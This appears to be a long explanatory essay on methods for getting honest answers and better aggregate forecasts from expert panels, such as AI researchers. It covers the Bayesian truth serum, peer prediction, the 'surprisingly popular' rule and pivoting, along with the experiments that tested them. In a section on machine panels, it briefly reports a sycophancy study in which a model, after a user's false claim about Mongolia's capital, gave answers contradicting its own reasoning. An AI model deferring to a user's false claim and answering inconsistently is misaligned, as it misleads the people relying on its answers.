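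Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, needs only one question and as few as two people. The organisers themselves work out what each answer implies about other people's answers. In the example with shares of 60% and 20%, they would treat a yes as a 50% forecast that another researcher will say yes, and a no as a 33% forecast. They would then pay each researcher according to how well that forecast fits another researcher's answer. They therefore need to know what respondents believed before forming their own views. A journal editor might have a fair idea of how often reviewers like a paper, but nobody knows the prior beliefs of AI researchers that well. The Bayesian truth serum avoids the problem by asking respondents for their predictions.

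Peer prediction also gives people a reason to collude. Suppose the payment is one dollar minus the Brier penalty. If everyone answers honestly, a researcher whose answer is yes expects 75 cents and one whose answer is no expects 78 cents. If they all agree to say no, each gets 89 cents.

Lehmann reports that Gao and colleagues tested this in 2014 with workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each player received one of two signals, reported one, and was paid according to how the report compared with another player's. Players could see the possible payments, and over many rounds they soon began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. A control group on fixed pay was more truthful. But the game made collusion unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort. In a survey where an honest answer requires an hour of thought, people on fixed pay might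 do less well.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, a group within a panel can raise its scores by colluding. If all the scores add up to zero, the group gains at the other members' expense and the panel's total stays the same. In the first example, suppose ten of the researchers who would have said no agree to say yes. If nobody else predicts this, the share of yes answers rises to 40%, and each of the ten scores log(0.40/0.20) = +0.69 instead of −0.11. A group of campaigners could therefore earn money by distorting the survey. The risk is probably greater in AI safety than in a survey of strangers, because the field is small and many people in it know one another.

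### What happened in experiments

The theory's assumptions rarely hold exactly, so its value depends on how people respond in practice. To test for honesty, researchers need questions where they know the truth or have a good substitute for it. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of them made up. One group could win $25 in a random draw. The other group was told that a scoring method rewarded honest answers and that the top third of scorers would get $25 each. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

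In another of their experiments, people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. The vote was real for one group and hypothetical for the others, some of whom were paid based on the truth serum. Lehmann describes a similar study by Barrage and Lee, who asked students to vote on donations to public goods.

Frank and colleagues asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them one cent for each head they reported. They told about half the workers that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third of scorers would get a 50-cent bonus.

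| Answer measured | Without the truth serum | With the truth serum | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items claimed, no reward for claims | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Invented items claimed, ten cents per claim | 42% | 14% | 0% |
| Votes to donate to the arts agency | 76% | 47% | 44% in a real vote |
| Students' votes to donate to public goods | 81% | 66% | 40% in a real vote |
| Coin flips reported as tails | 43% | 47% | 50% |

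The most impressive result is for invented items, where the truth serum removed the whole effect of the ten-cent reward for claiming to recognise them. People still claimed to recognise 57% of the real items, so they were not simply denying everything. The two donation studies disagree about how much bias remains. Weaver and Prelec had 114 voters in four groups, so chance alone could move each percentage by about nine points. In Barrage and Lee's study, the truth serum did no better than warning students about the bias beforehand.

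AI researchers are more like the psychologists surveyed by John, Loewenstein and Prelec than like Mechanical Turk workers. About 2,150 academic psychologists said whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. To preserve anonymity, the organisers donated to charity on each respondent's behalf, and they told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful the answers were. In that group, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% in the control group, and 23% admitted to stopping data collection early once they had the result they wanted, compared with 16%. More also admitted to falsifying data (1.7% compared with 0.6%), but that difference could be due to chance. For several of the more accepted practices, admission rates were almost the same in both groups.

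Nobody knows the true rates, but people seldom admit to misconduct they haven't committed, so the higher figures are probably more honest. Lehmann objects that the survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to each practice, so the organisers evidently expected some people to lie. Under the theory, honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest.

That extra question can also help estimate how much people conceal. Van de Schoot and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, asked PhD candidates such questions. In one group, 31% admitted to gift authorship (listing an author who did not earn it), and respondents thought that only 42% of those who had done it would admit it. If they were right, nearly three quarters of the group had done it. But when asked directly how common it was, the same respondents said 40%, so at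 least one of their guesses was badly off. An AI survey could ask what share of researchers at a company privately think its work is dangerous, and what share of those would admit it, but the resulting estimate would be just as unreliable.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Schoenegger had found in an earlier experiment that the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions. But when Schoenegger and Verheyen tested it on different questions in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), they found no significant difference between the answers of people with and without the truth serum. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They took the result as evidence against any effect above 0.1 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.1 is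 about the difference between 45% and 55% saying yes. Lehmann describes another study, by Baillon and colleagues, in which the truth serum made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills.

The truth serum may mainly help when people have a reason to misreport, which would explain these results. It had large effects when people could earn money by lying or give a generous answer at no cost, and smaller effects on questions with little at stake. Its value in an AI survey would then depend on how much experts distort their answers, which none of these experiments measured.

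### The scoring or the promise

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. His main criticism of the truth-serum experiments is that most did not test the scoring, because the researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and says it works. But if people just believe what the researchers tell them, scoring their answers at random would work as well as using Prelec's formula.

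The coin flips support him, because an honest person who flips tails learns nothing about other people's flips. Everyone already knows that a fair coin lands on tails half the time. The theory therefore gives her no reason to think that tails will be surprisingly common, so the promise probably produced the improvement. Frank and colleagues say that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty could explain it. In another experiment, with dice, they showed some people the current score of each answer and hid the scores from others. Both groups were more honest than the control group, and the rolls reported by the two groups did not differ significantly.

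The best reply comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec made no promise, did not explain the payments and did not ask for honesty. They gave 27 people a list of 60 items, a third of them invented, and showed them after each answer how much they had earned or lost. People claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed fewer than a control group on fixed pay. Lehmann accepts this as evidence that the scoring itself can work.

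However, the sample was only 27 people, and they had 60 similar questions in which to learn that claiming to recognize an unfamiliar name usually lost money. The payments also came from an earlier group's scores, so the participants could not affect them by colluding. An expert who answers ten different questions about AI and receives one score after the survey closes would have little chance to learn, so the survey would have to rely mostly on the promise to encourage honest answers.

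Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. People who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those given the truth serum. Believing that honesty pays evidently encourages honesty much more than signing an oath does, though this comparison cannot show whether the belief has to be true.

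Lehmann would prefer simpler methods that organisers can explain in full, such as choice matching, which bases part of each person's pay on the checkable forecasts of people who agree with them. But a full explanation can backfire. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied a scoring rule for questions where the researchers knew the correct answer. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. It therefore seems defensible for organisers to leave out the mathematics, provided that what they do say is accurate. They can truthfully say that honesty maximises the expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule, but for the truth serum they should add "if other people are honest too". Even then, the claim holds only if the theory's other assumptions are roughly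 correct.

AI experts may also be harder to persuade than the public. Barrage and Lee found that the promise increased honesty only among women and inexperienced respondents, and Lehmann suggests that it may not work on panels of experienced men. Many AI researchers know enough game theory to look up the formula and find its weaknesses. A standing panel such as LEAP could try to earn its members' trust by reporting scores after every wave, so that they could see whether honesty had raised their scores. But Gao and colleagues' players learned from repeated payments to coordinate on false answers.

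## Choosing among answers by what is surprisingly popular

Most experts can be wrong even when they answer honestly. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask the same two questions as the truth serum, but use the responses to look for the right answer instead of scoring respondents. They choose the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted on average, even if only a minority gave it.

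Prelec and colleagues' main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Most of those who say no presumably know about Harrisburg, and they expect many others to make the mistake. In the paper's illustrative model, 67% of respondents say yes, but respondents predict on average that 81% will. No is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, since 33% give it and only 19% were predicted to.

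Real respondents showed the same pattern when asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington (the capital is Olympia). *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that in Prelec's data, 68% said yes, and respondents predicted on average that 89% would.

In a press release, *In crowd wisdom, the 'surprisingly popular' answer can trump ignorance* (2017), Prelec sums up the argument as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". For the rule to select their answer, it must also be more popular than the panel predicted. People who think the earth is flat expect to be in the minority, but if the panel predicted that 5% of its members would hold that view and only 2% do, the rule rejects it.

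### Why the right answer is more common than predicted

In the Philadelphia model, respondents don't know whether the city is the capital, but they know what share of people would say yes in either case: 95.2% if it is the capital and 66.7% if it is not. A respondent who says yes is 66.7% confident that it is the capital, so she predicts a yes share of 0.667 × 95.2% + 0.333 × 66.7% = 86%. A respondent who says no is 83.3% confident that it is not, so she predicts 0.167 × 95.2% + 0.833 × 66.7% = 71%. Both predictions are too high because each is a weighted average of the true figure, 66.7%, and a higher one.

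The same thing happens with any question that has two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of respondents who give the right answer, and *b* the share who would give that same answer if it were wrong. A respondent who thinks it right with probability *q* predicts:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *a* − (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

If *a* is larger than *b*, her prediction is lower than *a* unless she is certain. *a* should be larger because people choose the answer their evidence favours, and evidence for an answer is more common when that answer is right. In the model, 33% say that Philadelphia is not the capital, but only 5% would say so if it were the capital.

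The usual remedy for a mistaken majority is to give more weight to confident respondents. Prelec and colleagues built a second model to show why this can fail. It uses the question "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?", which most people correctly answer yes.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
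| Share who would say yes if the city were the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so any method that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions differ, so a method that also uses them can distinguish the two questions.

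### What the rule guarantees

The proof assumes a very large panel whose members reason perfectly, share a common prior and know how popular each answer would be, whichever answer were true. The rule then picks the answer that the respondents' combined evidence best supports, which can still be false if that evidence is misleading. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit by asking whether an outcome is more likely than not "given current evidence".

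Nobody meets these assumptions exactly. McCoy and Prelec (2017) point out in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* that an expert may know better than others how common a disease is, so doctors making a diagnosis may not start from the same beliefs. But the rule still works if respondents predict the vote only for the case they think more likely. If they find the prediction too hard and all say 50%, the rule picks the majority's answer.

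With three or more options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, and the one with the largest excess need not be right. Prelec and colleagues therefore multiply each answer's share by a factor that depends on what the supporters of each answer predict. For two options, the factor for "no" is 1 plus a ratio, which is the yes share predicted by people who said no divided by the no share predicted by people who said yes. In the Philadelphia model, "no" gets 0.33 × (1 + 71%/14%) = 2.0, and "yes" gets 0.67 × (1 + 14%/71%) = 0.8. With more options, the factor has one such ratio for each rival answer. This version also assumes that people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than everyone else does.

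The basic rule also gives no probability. It treats an answer whose popularity exceeds the prediction by one point the same as one that exceeds it by 30. McCoy and Prelec's statistical model does estimate a probability, and on the original data it mostly chose the same answers as the simple rule. When they removed the predictions about other people from the model, its results became almost identical to majority voting, so the model needed those predictions to select answers that the majority had not chosen.

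Respondents who know the rule can manipulate it. Someone who wants "yes" to win can answer yes and predict that nobody else will. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying respondents according to the truth serum, but that brings back the problems of persuading experts that honest answers will earn them more.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students and others at American universities, totaling 116 people, judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 states was its capital. A group of 39 Mechanical Turk workers answered 80 true-or-false questions on general knowledge, and 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 modern artworks cost more than $30,000.

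Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In the studies that also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority, 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average. Chance could explain the last of these differences. (The letter gives the number of items with confidence ratings as 290, but McCoy and Prelec's count of 210 matches the sizes of the studies.)

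The gains varied by subject. On state capitals, the rule cut the majority's errors by 48%. Those questions suited the rule because asking about each state's largest city invites a mistake that informed people can predict. On general knowledge, the reduction was only 14%, although Prelec and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. People had little idea how others would answer these questions, and the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of them, compared with only 22% of items in the other studies.

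The art prices show how the rule can correct a bias that everyone shares. People who do not recognise an artwork sensibly guess that it is cheap, because most art is. A vote count includes this shared knowledge once for every respondent. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals said so only 10% of the time. Since respondents expected few votes for a high price, about 25% of the vote was enough to class a work as expensive under the rule.

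Majorities are probably right more often on ordinary questions than on these, so the rule would have fewer errors to correct. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. Even with ideal respondents, a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents had only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the rule, so a small study that finds no advantage is weak evidence against it.

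### Tests on forecasts

Some respondents already know a state capital when they are asked about it, so Lee and colleagues tested whether the rule also works for events that have not happened yet. Each week they asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to predict that week's games in the National Football League (NFL). They applied the rule to those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", 18 people in an average week. The rule picked the winner in 170 of the season's 256 games, slightly fewer than the 172.5 that the same people's majority got right, with a tie counting as half. Lee and colleagues had first reported 174 for the rule because of a coding error, which Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected in their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*.

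One game shows how easily the rule can fail with a small panel. Only 22% of the respondents expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but they predicted, on average, that this share would be 20%, so the rule selected the Browns. The Steelers won. No week had more than 33 of these respondents, so each vote counted for at least three percentage points, and the two-point gap that decided the choice was less than one vote.

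In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They also gave respondents a quiz to find out who knew the subject. The table shows how many outcomes each method got right, counting ties as half. The last column is for FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website that used statistical models.

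| Events | Respondents | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 NFL games | All students | 116.5 | 120 | 111 | 134 |
| 216 NFL games | Best quiz scores | 127.5 | 129 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 US election races, 2018 | Everyone | 87 | 87.5 | 88 | 95 |
| 110 US election races, 2018 | Self-rated experts | 85 | 84 | 79 | 95 |
| 110 US election races, 2018 | Best quiz scores | 87.5 | 88 | 91 | 95 |
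| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen fans | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 | 317 |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works slightly better than the alternatives when respondents have shown that they know the subject. It consistently beat the majority, but by margins of 2.5 games, 3.5 races and 6.5 games, which could easily be luck. Among people who merely called themselves experts on politics, the rule did clearly worse than the majority. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts beat the rule every time.

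The derivation suggests why forecasts are harder than factual questions. For ideal respondents, the right answer's actual share can exceed its predicted share by at most *a* − *b*. This limit can be large for state capitals, because some people know the answer, but nobody knows in advance who will win a game. Suppose 52% of fans back a team before games it goes on to win, and 48% back it before games it loses. The gap then cannot exceed four points, but in a panel of 18 people, one person changing their answer moves the actual share by almost six. Errors in the predictions add to the noise. In Lee and colleagues' data, the number of people respondents expected to agree with them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the number who did.

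Surveys on AI can cover both present facts and future events. A laboratory's staff know whether it has an unreleased model that passes a certain test, and they may also know that outsiders would guess wrong, as with the Philadelphia question. But no respondent knows when AI will be able to do most office jobs, and today's opinions may differ only slightly between a world where it happens in 2035 and one where it happens in 2045.

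### When respondents share their sources

The proof also assumes that respondents' evidence is independent once we know which answer is right. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, relax this assumption but cannot drop it entirely. Their example is a political question where everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources. As with election surveys, a larger sample does not correct the errors of a shared source, and asking respondents about one another does not correct them either.

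Their paper builds on a 2017 result by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, who showed that people's own beliefs are generally not enough to identify the truth, even with an unlimited number of people. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for each person's probability and, from some respondents, a prediction of the average probability. Suppose one researcher gives a milestone an 80% chance and expects the average to be 50%, while another gives it 20% and expects 35%. Extending the line through these two points gives an expected average of 55% if the milestone will be met and 30% if it will not. If the actual average is 53%, which is closer to 55%, the method's answer is yes. Unlike the surprisingly popular rule, the method comes with a guarantee for any number of possible outcomes. In an experiment where people forecast the price ranges of NFTs (digital collectibles), Chen and colleagues found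 that it beat both that rule and majority voting.

Others have tried the rule on machines, with mixed results. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) applied it to programs that sort data into categories. These programs don't predict each other's answers, so Luo and Liu trained additional models to predict how many of them would agree, and reported better results than majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for panels of language models, the rule should do no better than majority voting on average, and suggests that this is because language models share fewer of the systematic mistakes that the rule corrects in people. An inverted version of the rule did better than majority voting in their tests. Their main proof assumes that the models err independently, although they extend it to other cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*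 (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially the more accurate ones and those from the same developer. Asking a model directly for a prediction can also go wrong. In a transcript in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user claimed that the capital of Mongolia was Erdenet, and a model then had to answer a true-or-false question about the capital. The model reasoned that most people know it is Ulaanbaatar, then answered "false" and predicted that 95% would say "true". One of those two replies contradicted its reasoning, whichever city the question named.

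### An AI milestone by 2028

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether a milestone will be met by the end of 2028. Respondents predict, on average, that 20% will say yes, but 35% do. The rule therefore selects yes, although 65% of respondents disagree.

There is a story in which this makes sense. Before seeing any results, every researcher thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the work is on track. If it is, 35% of them will have seen encouraging unpublished results, and if it is not, 10% will have seen results that look encouraging but mislead. Those who have seen such results now think it 64% likely that the work is on track, and predict a yes share of 0.64 × 35% + 0.36 × 10% = 26%. The others think it 27% likely and predict 17%. The average prediction is 0.35 × 26% + 0.65 × 17% = 20%. Since 35% is the share that should say yes if the work is on track, the rule has found something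 that the majority missed. (The work could still run into trouble before 2028, of course.)

Now suppose the 35% are a group who read the same newsletters and listen to the same podcasts, and who would say yes whether or not the work was on track. They know how many of them there are, so they predict that 35% will say yes. The other 65% rarely meet them and predict 12%. The average prediction is 0.35 × 35% + 0.65 × 12% ≈ 20%.

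| | Some have seen results | Like-minded group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 35% | 35% |
| Share who would say yes if the work were off track | 10% | 35% |
| Prediction by those who say yes | 26% | 35% |
| Prediction by those who say no | 17% | 12% |
| Average prediction | 20% | 20% |
| Answer chosen by the rule | Yes | Yes |
| What the 35% reveals about the work | It is on track | Nothing |

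The rule gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second the 15-point gap measures only how badly outsiders misjudge the size of the group. The newsletters may be right, but someone would have to examine their arguments to find out, because counting their readers adds no evidence. Researchers who otherwise disagree may also share a source if they consult the same AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence on forecasters, because many people can privately consult one authoritative source.

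The rule's answer in the second story also depends on which mistake the outsiders make. If they had overestimated the group and predicted 50%, the average prediction would have been 45%, and the rule would have given the answer that the milestone would be missed, even though no researcher had changed her mind.

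## Correcting an average forecast with predictions of the average

The surprisingly popular rule chooses among a few answers, but AI surveys mostly collect probabilities and dates, which organisers summarise with a mean or a median. If the organisers also ask each respondent to predict the mean forecast, they can correct the actual mean using the gap between it and the respondents' predictions.

### Why a plain average gives shared evidence too much weight

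Averaging works well when forecasters have separate evidence, because their errors tend to cancel out. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) notes that a plain average is the best crowd forecast if the sources are independent and equally good. But AI researchers share much of their evidence.

Suppose a survey asks for the probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Everyone has seen the published evidence, which suggests 14%. Each respondent also has private evidence, such as her own experiments, and the probabilities it suggests average 46% across the panel. If everyone weights the published and private evidence equally, the mean forecast is 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 46% = 30%.

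If each private piece of evidence were independent and as informative as the published evidence, someone who could see all the evidence of 100 such respondents would have 101 equally good pieces. She would therefore give the published evidence a weight of 1/101 and arrive at 45.7%. The plain average gives it a weight of one half, however large the panel is. The median has much the same problem, because the published evidence pulls every forecast towards 14%.

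### Pivoting away from the predicted average

Palley's remedy, pivoting, moves the average forecast away from the average that respondents predicted. He and Jack Soll published it in 2019 (Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*). To derive it, let *s* be the figure that the shared evidence points to, *θ* the right answer, and *w* the weight that each respondent gives to her private evidence. If the private evidence is right on average, the mean forecast in a large panel is:

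*x* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wθ*

A respondent who has to predict this mean knows *s* but hasn't seen the others' private evidence. Her best guess is that it averages out at the right answer, and her best estimate of the right answer is her own forecast. Across the panel, the mean prediction is therefore:

*z* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wx*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *x* − *z* = *w*(*θ* − *x*), and so:

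*θ* = *x* + (*x* − *z*)/*w*

In the example, *z* is 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 30% = 22%. The gap between *x* and *z* is eight points. Dividing it by 0.5 gives 16 points, and adding those to *x* gives a corrected estimate of 46%.

The organisers don't normally know *w*. But *w* cannot be more than 1, so the correction should be at least as large as the gap. Minimal pivoting makes the smallest such correction, which gives 38%. If *w* were 0.25, the same 30% and 22% would imply 62%.

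If only a fraction *p* of the panel has private evidence, the formula divides by *pw* instead of *w*. Suppose a fifth of the panel works at AI companies and gives half its weight to what it sees there, while everyone else relies on published evidence. Then *pw* is 0.1, and a gap of two points gives a correction of 20 points.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends doubling the minimal correction, which gives 46% in the example. In a large panel that fits the model, a correction of *k* times the gap multiplies the mean's original bias by 1 − *kpw*. Since *pw* is between 0 and 1, a *k* of up to 2 can never make the bias larger, but a higher *k* might, by overshooting. Rilling also calculates that, if the model is right, someone who thinks all values of *p* and *w* are equally likely should expect the double correction to beat the minimal one 94% of the time.

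### Other ways to use the same answers

In this model, a respondent whose own forecast is exactly right also predicts the mean exactly. (Replacing her forecast with *θ* in (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* × forecast gives *x*.) Two alternatives to pivoting use this fact. We can illustrate them by dividing the panel from the example into five equal groups.

| Group | Private evidence points to | Own forecast | Predicted mean | Gap between forecast and prediction |
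|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 16% | 15% | 1 point |
| B | 30% | 22% | 18% | 4 |
| C | 38% | 26% | 20% | 6 |
| D | 50% | 32% | 23% | 9 |
| E | 94% | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Average | 46% | 30% | 22% | 8 |

In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023), Palley and Ville Satopää choose weights that make the panel's combined prediction of the mean as accurate as possible, then apply those weights to the forecasts. Weights of 64% for group E and 36% for group D give a combined prediction of 30%, which is the actual mean. The same weights give a combined forecast of 0.64 × 54% + 0.36 × 32% = 46%.

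Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, counts the people who overestimated the mean forecast. In the model, these are the people whose own forecasts are above the right answer. Only group E, a fifth of the panel, predicted a mean above the actual 30%, so a fifth of the forecasts should be too high. The right answer must then lie between group D's 32% and group E's 54%, and the method picks 32%. More varied forecasts would narrow the range.

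In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) weight each person's forecast by the gap between it and her prediction of the mean forecast. They reason that when the gap is large, private evidence has moved her forecast further from the one that shared information alone would support. In the example, group E gets half the total weight and the estimate is 41%. Someone who forecasts 95% and knows that nobody agrees with her would also get a very large weight, whether or not she has evidence.

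McCoy and Prelec's statistical model uses votes and predicted vote shares, so the organisers would first have to convert each forecast into a yes or a no, which discards information because forecasts of 16% and 32% both become a no. The model then finds the starting beliefs and the frequencies of evidence for each answer that best explain the votes and predictions. It allows for careless predictions and, when respondents answer several questions, estimates each respondent's expertise.

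### Coins, quizzes and basketball games

Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, with 46 to 165 people per question. In the coin tasks, which Palley and Soll designed, people estimated how often a biased coin would land on heads. Everyone saw the same sample of flips, and some or all people also saw further flips. The table shows how much each method reduced error compared with the plain mean, and a minus sign means a larger error. It combines the five levels of the science quiz, and likewise the two rounds of the basketball tournament.

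| Task | Questions | Median | Minimal pivoting | Double correction | Palley and Satopää's weights | Peker's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone saw different extra flips | 72 | −4% | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, some people saw different extra flips | 24 | −14% | 16% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Coins, some people saw the same extra flips | 24 | −10% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 36 | −4% | 5% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
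| Prices of pictured groceries | 10 | −3% | 7% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| True-or-false science statements | 500 | 0% | 7% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| College basketball games | 120 | −1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Only the basketball games were real forecasts, and the gains there were close to zero. Lehmann interprets these results as no significant improvement over the mean. Rilling marks three of the methods as better in the larger set of 96 games, but only at the lenient 10% significance level. In those games, even the best multiplier chosen with hindsight would have reduced the error only from 0.434 to 0.431.

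One explanation is that the respondents knew little about basketball. Lehmann reports that their average Brier score was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. A method for recovering private evidence can't help if people have none. AI experts presumably know more about their subject than these respondents knew about basketball, but they may not know much more about what AI will be able to do in 2040.

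In the coin tasks, the gain from minimal pivoting was 16% when informed people saw different extra flips and 8% when they all saw the same ones. Employees of one AI company who have all tried the same unreleased model are like the second group, because they all have the same extra evidence.

The best multiplier varied from 1.5 to 7.8 across the twelve datasets and was above 2 in nine of them, so the double correction was too small more often than too large. No single multiplier would have suited every task. The double correction also did badly in panels of about five people.

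Peker's method needs an even larger panel. In his analysis of 48 coins, it had no reliable advantage over the mean with ten people per coin, and had the lowest error of all the methods only with more than 30. With 100 people, its typical error was about 20% to 36% smaller than the mean's and 27% to 43% smaller than the median's. On quiz questions, it did best relative to the other methods when people's answers varied widely. That is encouraging for AI, where forecasts also vary widely.

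Martinie and colleagues tested their weights on the 500 science statements, which they had written for the test. Each of 459 people judged 100 of them. The weights reduced the average Brier penalty by 0.066 compared with the plain mean, but this version also used extremising, which pushes a probability further from 50%. When they extremised the other methods too, the advantage was 0.062 over the mean and 0.034 over minimal pivoting, so the weights themselves evidently helped. They did not test the median. On basketball forecasts, they found no significant difference between the methods.

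Extremising does not require asking forecasters a second question. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the argument for it by proving that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is too cautious. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) choose how far to extremise by estimating how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Martinie and colleagues report that this method beat plain averaging on a large set of geopolitical forecasts, which is better evidence from real forecasting than there is for pivoting.

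Extremising and pivoting can move an average forecast in opposite directions. With the formula that Martinie and colleagues used, extremising lowers a mean of 30% to 11%, whereas pivoting raised the same mean to at least 38%. Extremising makes sense if forecasters who lack evidence stay near 50%. In the milestone example, they would stay near the published 14%, so lowering the mean would make it less accurate.

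Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared methods on 14 sets of human forecasts. Minimal pivoting and the plain mean each did well on some sets, but neither did so consistently.

### Whether AI forecasts fit the model

None of these tests used forecasts about AI, so the case for correcting such forecasts rests mainly on the model's assumptions. The most important assumption is that private evidence is right on average. Suppose respondents judge a milestone from published benchmarks and their own trials of AI models. Either source could be misleading if it relies on tidy, self-contained tasks, which AI handles better than messy ones. In the table, the right answer is always 20% and everyone gives the two sources equal weight.

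| | Only the benchmarks mislead | Both mislead | Only the trials mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks point to | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Private trials average | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Mean forecast | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Mean prediction | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Minimal correction | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Correction with *w* = 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Pivoting works as intended when only the benchmarks are misleading. When both sources share the bias, the mean forecast equals the mean prediction, so pivoting corrects nothing and the 20-point error remains. When only the trials are misleading, the full correction doubles the error from 10 points to 20. The organisers cannot recognise this case from the answers, because they would also see a mean forecast of 30% and a mean prediction of 25% if the trials were right and the benchmarks too pessimistic. The method by Chen and colleagues is similarly limited,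 because it works despite any individual's error only if the errors across the panel do not add up to a large one.

The model also assumes that people who see the same evidence draw the same conclusion from it, but AI experts often don't. Suppose nobody has private evidence, and half the panel reads the published results as implying 50% while the other half reads them as implying 10%. The mean forecast is 30%. If the sceptics assume that everyone agrees with them and predict an average of 10%, while the others predict 34%, the mean prediction is 22%. These two means match the original example, so the formula again gives 38% or 46%. But here the gap between them arises only because the sceptics misjudge their colleagues' views, so it contains no information about AI.

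In theory, the organisers could estimate *w* from the answers. In the table of five groups, a forecast ten points higher goes with a prediction five points higher, so *w* is 0.5. With real respondents, though, an exaggerated false consensus effect would make the estimate of *w* too high and the correction too small.

Respondents might instead repeat the result of an earlier survey. Suppose last year's mean was 22%, and a widely publicised new model has since raised everyone's forecast by eight points. If they all predict that the mean will be 22% again, minimal pivoting adds another eight points to the current mean, which counts the new model twice. The estimated *w* would be zero because the predictions don't vary with the forecasts, and the full formula would give no answer.

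Pivoting also magnifies chance errors, which matters for small panels of experts. If 59 people, the number of safety leaders surveyed in 2026, give forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 points and predictions of the average with a standard deviation of 15, the mean forecast has a standard error of 3.3 points. The double correction has a standard error of about 7 points if predictions follow forecasts as they do in the model with *w* = 0.5, and 10.5 if the two are unrelated. With standard errors this large, a correction of 16 points could easily be mostly noise.

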